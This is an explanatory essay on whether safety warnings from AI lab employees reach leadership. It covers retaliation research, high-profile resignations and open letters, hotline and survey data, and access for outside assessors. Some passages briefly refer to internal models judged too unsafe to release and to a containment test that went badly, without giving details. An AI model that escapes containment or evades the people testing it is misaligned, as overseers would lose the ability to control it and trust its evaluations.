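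Even Grassley's act might not have helped the three researchers. As introduced, it covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, but not to private evaluators.

Broad protection also has a drawback. In 2020 Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider published a laboratory experiment in which some participants played employees who could report a manager's misconduct to a prosecutor. When employees needed only a sincere belief to be protected, they filed more truthful reports but also more false ones, and prosecutors took reports less seriously. The effect was milder when protection required hard evidence. But requiring hard evidence would leave many warnings about AI unprotected, because an evaluator often sees only part of a problem.

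### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

A dismissal can frighten people into silence even if it was completely justified, because colleagues react to what they know about it. Imagine an evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that their company punishes people for raising safety concerns. The company then fires three safety researchers and gives only a vague reason. If the evaluator considers this four times as likely at a company that punishes critics, the chance rises to

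0.1 × 4 / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.31.

If the company instead gives convincing evidence of ordinary misconduct, the dismissals might seem only 1.2 times as likely at such a company, and the chance rises to 12%. The facts could be the same in both cases. A company that says little to protect itself in court may therefore hear fewer warnings from its employees.

In a classic 1965 experiment on the effects of seeing others punished, Albert Bandura showed children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult punished copied fewer of the attacks than those who saw the adult rewarded. But when Bandura offered treats for showing what the adult had done, the difference disappeared, so the children who saw the punishment had learned just as much. Hitting a doll is very different from reporting a failed test, but frightened evaluators presumably also still know what they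 knew before. A leader may be able to recover that information by asking them individually and visibly rewarding their answers.

Research on whistleblowers gives people some reason to fear retaliation. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large US corporate frauds and found that 82% of the named employees who exposed one said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. But people who go public about a major fraud are an extreme group. In US government surveys in 1992 and 2010, about a third of the federal employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats.

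It is less clear how much fear changes behavior. A 2005 meta-analysis of 26 samples by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran found that personal and workplace factors, including the threat of retaliation, were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they actually did. Studies that ask employees to imagine a dismissal may therefore overstate its effect. In a 2016 experiment by James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault, a hotline notice that vividly described protections against retaliation made participants less willing to report, apparently because it reminded them of the danger.

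The evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI comes mainly from Korbak et al., who wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They know many of those people, but they also have an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. Wang may be right that the message to staff was that working closely with outsiders is dangerous, but showing this would require evidence of what employees did before and after October, such as how often they asked permission to share something with METR or how many reports they filed under their own names.

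The reported phone checks could lead staff to avoid conversations with outsiders that the company's rules allow, for fear that it may inspect their phones. In a similar case, Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in 2013, although reading them was legal.

If Wang's account is complete, OpenAI fired someone over a mistake she reported within minutes, and the next person to open the wrong email has a reason to close it and say nothing. OpenAI may know facts that make her case look very different, but colleagues who haven't heard them can respond only to the version they know.

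The US nuclear regulator can act on a chilling effect without first having to prove illegal retaliation. In March 2016, it wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority asking it to fix one at its Watts Bar plant, where interviews had convinced the regulator that operators didn't feel free to raise safety concerns. Some nuclear companies have a panel of senior managers review proposed dismissals to check for retaliation and to plan what to tell the person's colleagues.

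Before an AI lab dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with an outside assessor, it could have a panel review the decision, with at least one member from outside the management chain. The panel could examine confidential evidence that staff can't see and tell them whether it supported the decision. Before the next investigation, the lab could also name someone to approve requests to share information with assessors the same day and keep a record of each approval. Employees who followed that process could then point to the record instead of relying on their memory of what was normal at the time.

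## Resignations, open letters and other public dissent

An employee who no longer trusts the company's internal channels can resign and publicly explain why, or stay and sign an open letter. The economist Albert Hirschman studied such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain to someone who could fix the problem (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work.

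Hirschman began by asking why competition from trucks hadn't forced Nigeria's railway to improve its poor service. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to trucks, while public money covered the railway's losses. But managers can safely ignore complaints from customers who can't leave. Speaking up therefore tends to work best when people could leave but haven't yet.

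Suppose a fifth of a lab's employees doubt its strategy, and so does a fifth of every group of new hires. Each year 30% of the doubters and 10% of everyone else leave, and the lab replaces them. The doubters' share of the staff then falls toward about 8%, the point at which they make up a fifth of the people leaving as well as a fifth of those arriving. If the lab also doubles in size every year, their share settles at about 17%. A fast-growing lab therefore has a larger share of doubters, but most of them are recent hires who don't know what the company used to promise.

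Hirschman also considered problems that people can't escape by leaving. A researcher who quits a lab still has to live with whatever its models do. Hirschman thought people in this position may stay too long, because they believe things would get worse without them, or may leave to fight the organization from outside.

### From Jan Leike to Zoë Hitzig

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time and, by his account, raised his concerns before leaving. He joined Anthropic within weeks. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that growing distrust of Sam Altman and OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. OpenAI was losing some of its most demanding critics to a competitor, but the field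 lost less because Leike kept working on the same problem.

The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June 2024. More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, about half of them anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signers wanted "a culture of open criticism" and an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by directors, but its reply did not address the request for a route outside the company.

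Two more researchers left publicly in February 2026, within about a week of each other. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described it as a week of departures by people building safety guardrails. Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and worked on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. His farewell letter warned of a world "in peril" but gave hardly any specifics, as Landymore complained in *Doom and Gloom*. He may have been protecting confidential information, but a letter that vague doesn't give executives a specific problem to fix.

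Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, made a much more specific criticism in an essay for The New York Times. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT because people tell the chatbot private things that could be used to manipulate them. She also suggested other ways to pay for the service, so leaders could tell what she wanted even if they rejected her argument.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the posts in full. Coxon had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many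 executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but express fear in private.

Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he thought, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought a private company should not make that gamble. He favored agreements between labs to slow down, and possibly a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked other researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

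None of the posts alleges a broken rule or a hidden test result. Coxon told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that pressure to race would eventually lead it to skip steps in oversight. He disagreed about strategy, so a noncompliance report would have been the wrong way to raise his concern.

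Coxon left after about four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by making the company's technology sound powerful, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. His short stay also limited what he could have seen. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that some critics put his stay at only six weeks, and that skeptics noticed The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the posts. People who want publicity routinely give interviews in advance, so the timing is weak evidence about whether the warning was right.

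The first post drew more than 150 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributed much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centers by then, and to people sharing what others were already sharing. Executives who judged the three warnings by audience size would have given Leike's far too little weight.

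### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, though he believed it was trying its best. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more worried, and that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

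An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had always been open about AI's risks and had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. This reply addressed doubts about the safeguards, but Coxon's main objection was to the race.

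Dario Amodei came closer to answering Coxon. Four days after the resignation, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). According to paddo, he told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They still differed on the remedy, because Amodei's proposal did not involve halting training. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over the preceding months, so the resignation may have had little to do with the change.

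The replies are good evidence that senior safety staff at Anthropic could talk openly about extinction, even when it was bad for business. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded that it pause the sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Admitting to having no plan seems unlikely to help sell shares, which is a reason to doubt some critics' view that such warnings are hype that raises the labs' valuations.

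They are weaker evidence that staff can criticize the company's decisions. In a 2022 memo, Amodei had put the chance of a somewhat wider range of disasters at 20 to 30 percent, so Hubinger was hardly contradicting his boss. He also did not endorse the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. A harder test would be an employee publicly naming a particular launch and arguing that the executive who approved it was wrong. Hubinger and Marks also led teams, so a new hire might reasonably doubt that the company would be as tolerant of them.

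### Researchers who are hard to replace

A threat to leave carries more weight when the employer can't find a replacement. In an October 2 Axios article, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that a small group of elite researchers had gained extraordinary influence over OpenAI and other labs. Competition for them had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

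Her clearest example is that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Anthropic researchers complicated their company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

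An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company has a lot of internal debate but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Sources close to the companies said that executives had also adapted to a political backlash and, expecting some regulation, wanted to shape it. These explanations could all be true, since the same safety incidents alarmed researchers, executives and voters. Researchers have a reason to exaggerate their influence, and executives to play it down. Better evidence of that influence would be a case in which researchers got their way against both the executives' own judgment and public opinion. Brockman's donation comes closest, but by then the political group may have become a liability anyway.

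Curi also noted a limit to OpenAI's tolerance, the dismissal of three employees the day before her article appeared.

Most employees have far less bargaining power than these researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs a lab $100,000 to replace someone in operations and $50 million to delay a launch. On cost alone, 500 operations staff would have to threaten to quit to justify the delay, while one researcher would be enough if their departure would cost $50 million. A recruiter or junior evaluator with a work visa and unvested shares can't bargain like a famous scientist. Junior people may still know more about a particular failed test. They can pass what they know to a famous colleague, but the warning could get lost in the extra handover.

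Employees who have little power individually can have more when they act together, as when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 unless Altman returned. In July 2026, between 1,100 and 1,400 employees of frontier labs, depending on the report, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, which made it safer for junior staff to sign but also made each signature weaker evidence of a willingness to disagree with the boss.

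### Unreleased models and a letter to former colleagues

In November the criticism turned to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees of frontier labs felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

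This and Marks's observation that senior people worry more could both be true, because an executive can be very worried about AI in general without knowing how badly a recent containment test went. If that is the explanation, the details aren't reaching executives, and more speeches about existential risk won't help.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. It also said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model.

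Two days later Shaya Zarkesh published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), an open letter explaining why he had quit Anthropic about three months earlier. He had joined in October 2024 and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He credits the company with sincere efforts and real sacrifices, but argues that it has a built-in reason to think badly of its competitors, because it justifies pushing AI forward partly on the grounds that it can't trust others to lead. In his view, the more charitably Anthropic's staff view OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own acceleration.

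Zarkesh thinks this affects individuals as well, because altruistic people find it very painful to consider that their work may do harm. He didn't recognize the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left Anthropic and talked to hundreds of people outside it. While still there, he had described its culture as a "hive mind", according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Business Insider report. He now urges former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry.

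Zarkesh's reasoning since he left may be motivated too, because someone who has given up a good job would like to conclude that leaving was right. He writes that his conviction grew after he left, which could be because he heard better arguments outside the company or because he no longer had colleagues who would defend it.

### A healthy culture or a failure of internal voice

A count of resignations and open letters can't settle whether employees at an AI lab feel safe to dissent and are heard when they do. Admirers of the labs can argue that frightened employees wouldn't tell the world that their product might kill everyone. Critics can answer that people seldom give up their shares or go to a journalist if their leaders are listening. By Zarkesh's account, few people leave Anthropic, but those who stay may be content, waiting for shares to vest, or staying because they believe things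 would get worse without them.

Public dissent is easier to interpret when we know whether the person first raised the same objection internally, and what reply they got. Leike says he did raise his. Coxon's posts don't mention doing so, and four months gave him little time to try. A resignation may only mean that someone lost a fair debate if leaders had already heard the argument and answered it, but if they first learned of it from X, their internal channels failed.

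The later careers of people who spoke publicly and stayed would also be revealing. If Hubinger and Marks still have the same influence in two years, that will reassure other team leads, but junior staff would learn more from what happens to someone at their own level.

Whether employees give their names may be the most useful clue so far to what they feel free to say. In September, Anthropic researchers said under their own names that AI could kill everyone. In November, employees anonymously said that executives were out of touch. Some may have withheld their names only to protect secrets about unreleased models, but an opinion about an executive reveals no technical secret. The difference suggests that staff at these labs feel much freer to express fear of the technology than to criticize the people in charge of it.

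## Measuring whether bad news reaches the top

A chief executive who hears few complaints can't tell from that alone whether the company has few problems or staff aren't reporting them. Suppose one lab has 20 serious problems and staff report each with a probability of 10%, while another has 4 and staff report each with a probability of 50%. On average, both chief executives receive two reports. But the first lab is about twice as likely to produce no reports, since 0.9^20 is about 12% and 0.5^4 is about 6%. In this example, receiving no reports is slight evidence that the lab is the one with 20 problems.

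To tell the two labs apart, a leader needs to know something about how many problems exist or how willing people are to report them, since counting reports more carefully doesn't help.

### Hospital units that recorded more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson joined a team of Harvard researchers who were counting medication errors in hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors. But across eight units, she found higher detected error rates where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly (*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson 1996). According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units seemed to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

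Edmondson then brought in a second researcher, who interviewed and observed staff without knowing her results or hypotheses. In the two units with the most recorded errors, nurses said that mistakes were natural and that documenting them was normal. Other units could be harsh. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse who, after an error, "was made to feel like a two-year-old".

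Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences. If a unit records ten times as many errors as another but makes 20% fewer, each of its errors must be 12.5 times as likely to be recorded. A gap that large is possible because hospitals miss so many errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff reported.

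Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knows how many errors each unit really made. Units with sicker patients give more drugs and so have more chances to make mistakes. The study is a good reason not to punish a team for a high count, but a rising count can still mean things are getting worse.

A lab can estimate what share of problems its staff report by also looking for problems in a second way. Suppose independent reviewers go through test logs and find ten problems, three of which staff had already reported. That suggests a reporting rate of about 30%, so if staff reported 12 problems in all, there were probably about 40. With only ten problems in the sample, the rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%, which puts the total between about 18 and 180. The 30% figure is also probably too high, because problems that are easy to see tend to turn up both in the logs and in staff reports.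 But even a rough estimate would distinguish many labs where staff report few problems from those where they report most.

### Hotline reports and lawsuits

Companies often treat a hotline report as bad news about the company. Many executive teams aimed for zero reports, according to researchers who spoke to compliance officers and wrote on the website of NAVEX Global (2018), which sells hotline systems. A company can easily get zero reports by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

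In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) used NAVEX data to study nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts.

The effects were modest in the first year. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarizes an earlier version of the study, which compared companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. The heavier users had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits a year later and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

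If reports were mainly a sign of trouble, companies with more of them should have had more lawsuits, so the result is good evidence against a goal of zero reports. It is weaker evidence that reports prevent lawsuits. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also older and more profitable, and companies with weak governance used theirs less. Stubben and Welch controlled for related differences between companies, but good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits in ways the controls don't capture. The researchers also couldn't read the text of the reports.

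Applying the result to AI labs takes some caution. More than half of the reports concerned matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of a lab's worst failures, because if a lab ignores an evaluator's warning about a weapons safeguard, nobody has a reason to sue until someone misuses the model.

The Ethics Resource Center (2010) found that just 3 in 100 internal reports of misconduct came through a hotline. A lab that counts only its hotline reports would miss concerns that an evaluator raises with a manager or posts in Slack.

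### Surveys, delays and test reports

An anonymous survey is a more direct measure of willingness to speak, but its results depend on who answers. If 60% of staff respond and 80% of them say they can raise concerns without fear, the true share among all staff could be from 48% to 88%, because nobody knows what the other 40% think. Frightened people may be especially likely to ignore a survey from their employer.

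The average can also hide the answers of the people who matter most, so a lab should break the results down by rank and tenure, especially during rapid hiring, when newcomers can raise the average for a while. But if only four senior evaluators joined before 2024, reporting that group's results separately would nearly identify them. Most employers therefore don't report results for very small groups. An outside firm that keeps the individual answers could still look for patterns in them.

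Leaders can also measure how long a problem takes to get from the first person who notices it to someone who can act on it. But the average delay leaves out problems that never arrive, so it can rise when reporting improves. Suppose a lab has ten problems, of which six reach an executive after two days each and four never do. The average delay is two days. If the lab improves and three of the missing problems arrive after 20 days each, the average rises to eight days. A lab could avoid being misled by starting from incidents it already knows about and working backwards to find who knew first.

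The share of reports that investigators substantiate is even harder to interpret. A low share could mean that many reports are unfounded or that investigators don't look very hard, and a high one could mean that only people with proof dare to report. According to the Journal of Accountancy, audit committee members in one study found anonymous reports less credible than named ones and were less willing to spend resources on them. If investigators do the same, they will confirm fewer anonymous reports and conclude that they were right to doubt them. An outside investigator could check for this bias by reinvestigating a sample of closed cases.

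Test reports can show whether a reporting channel works. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes sent nearly 250 companies four inquiries about possible accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. About 10% didn't respond in a timely way. A lab could easily repeat this test every few months. But a prompt reply to an invented report doesn't show that employees trust the channel or that anyone would act against a powerful executive.

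In exit interviews, people no longer fear losing their jobs, but they may still want a reference, own shares in the company or hope to come back. They may also not yet know what they think, since some people, like Shaya Zarkesh, recognize their own motivated reasoning only after leaving. A second interview six months later, with someone from outside the company, would probably reveal more.

### Managers and staff at Boeing

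Comparing what people at different levels of an organization say can be more informative than any company-wide score. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture. A panel of 24 experts read more than 4,000 pages of documents, used seven surveys and interviewed more than 250 people, and published its review in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the organization over safety culture. Boeing had a reporting system and a policy against retaliation, but some interviewees doubted that the system would keep communication open or protect them.

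Hindsight is unlikely to explain the finding, because the panel did most of its work before the cover over an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024. Boeing had about 170,000 employees, far more than any AI lab, and the gap between executives' and staff's views may be smaller in a company of 5,300. But Boeing's executives had surveys and a reporting system too, and evidently still saw things more favorably than many of their staff did. A lab's leaders could test themselves by predicting their staff's survey answers before seeing the results.

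### What outsiders have measured at AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven outside experts grade nine AI companies in six areas, and one of the 37 indicators concerns reporting culture. To meet its standard, a company should have an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It should also have few leaks and no credible retaliation cases for two years.

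None of the nine entries for this indicator cites such a survey. They rely mostly on press reports, court cases and published policies. The entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral record no known whistleblowers, retaliation or leaks, but an outsider would see the same thing whether staff spoke freely or were too frightened to speak. Google's entry is longer, but one of its cases concerns a manager's sexual boasting to clients, and a judge dismissed the employee's claims. The standard on leaks has a similar weakness, because terrified staff leak very little.

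The 70% threshold could also be too easy to pass. Suppose 30% of a lab's 300 safety evaluators feel able to speak, as do 75% of its 5,000 other employees. The company-wide figure is about 72%, so the lab passes even though most of its evaluators don't feel able to speak.

The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies 0 out of 10 for measuring whether their reporting systems work, which would include tracking outcomes, delays and retaliation. It gives a zero when it finds no information, so some companies may collect these figures privately. But staff at those companies can't use figures they never see to decide whether to trust a reporting channel.

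The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the part on whistleblowing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all chose the most favorable option on how independently their investigators can work. Those answers may be accurate, but the institute didn't survey employees, who are best placed to contradict them.

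AIWI, the whistleblower support group, has opened an anonymous survey to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey, developed with Coventry University, covers what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people know about. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI promises not to rank companies. This removes one reason to exaggerate but makes the results less useful to any particular lab.

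People choose whether to take part, so those with grievances may be overrepresented. AIWI also advertises that it collects no metadata, but says further down the same page that it monitors metadata on survey completion to catch impostors. Reading that might well deter a nervous evaluator from completing the survey. It is hard to check that respondents work at a lab while guaranteeing that nobody can identify them.

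The interviews described in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* suggest what such a survey might find. Many current and former insiders didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A count of dismissals would miss these consequences. The interviews can't show how common these views are, since people who talk to a whistleblower support group are probably more worried than most.

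External disclosures are another indirect measure. AIWI has documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of AI insiders who raised concerns outside their company, and reports that anonymous disclosures through journalists now far outnumber public ones. This could mean that people trust internal channels less or fear exposure more, but reporters have also become much more interested in AI companies.

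### Sixteen employees and a question about automation

Anthropic also polls some of its staff about its models, though these polls don't measure the company's culture. The company uses their answers in decisions about risk, so it matters whether people answer freely and how the company handles unwelcome answers.

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. According to the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks, 11 thought this unlikely, 3 thought it likely and 2 thought the model already could. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more alarming answers. Some of them had also given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different threshold or were more pessimistic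 about the model's abilities on reflection.

Asking people to clarify a confusing answer is reasonable, but contacting only those on one side can move the result in only one direction. Some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds. The five also knew by then which answer had prompted a query from their employer, which was a strong hint to anyone inclined to act like Prendergast's "yes men".

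METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had based its conclusion about the model's abilities primarily on these 16 people's poll answers, because the model had become too capable for most of the company's automated tests. METR also noted that one respondent had never directly answered that the chance was below 50%, and it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

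Anthropic included internal survey results again in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, so a set procedure would help. It could choose respondents at random from everyone who has used the model for a set time, have an outsider question either all of them again or none, and publish both the first and final answers.

### What assessors can learn by talking to staff

METR found the missing answer by examining someone else's evidence. An assessor who can also talk to employees in private can hear bad news without it passing through any managers first.

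Assessors' findings depend heavily on whom they interview. If seven people at a company of 5,300 know about a failed test, interviews with 50 randomly chosen employees have only about a 6% chance of including one of them. If the same seven are among 60 people who worked on the launch, interviews with 20 randomly chosen members of that group have about a 95% chance. Assessors therefore need a full list of who worked on a launch, and they should choose the interviewees themselves. They also need written permission for staff to speak to them.

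Anthropic promises outside reviewers much more access to documents than to people. Under its July policy, reviewers receive a nearly unredacted risk report and can expect some answers to follow-up questions, but the procedure doesn't include staff interviews. They may publish criticism of the company's conduct as long as they protect confidential information. The policy requires this review only in some cases, such as when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the company's trust asks for one. A separate review about once a year checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

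In September Anthropic went further and said it would let METR and other evaluators verify its safety practices, as Nolan reported. This would help an evaluator with an ignored warning only if verification includes private conversations.

OpenAI's November pilot provides for discussions with employees. OpenAI's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face break-in drew criticism for giving METR too little time and access. The pilot is too recent to judge by its results, but outsiders could already ask OpenAI who chooses the interviewees and whether managers learn their names.

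Assessors also have limited time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had early access to its GPT-5.5 model but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because METR lacked capacity and partly to prioritize a longer collaboration with the company. OpenAI also said that evaluators need its approval to publish pre-launch results, and that it has the final say over what appears in its system cards. A finding from a private interview could therefore reach the assessor but not the public.

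Even a short visit could show whether a particular piece of bad news has reached the top. The assessor could ask the chief executive to write down the five most serious unresolved problems with the latest model, and ask the evaluators who tested it to do the same. If several evaluators list a problem that the chief executive has never heard of, the assessor can ask each manager between them when they learned of it and whom they told.
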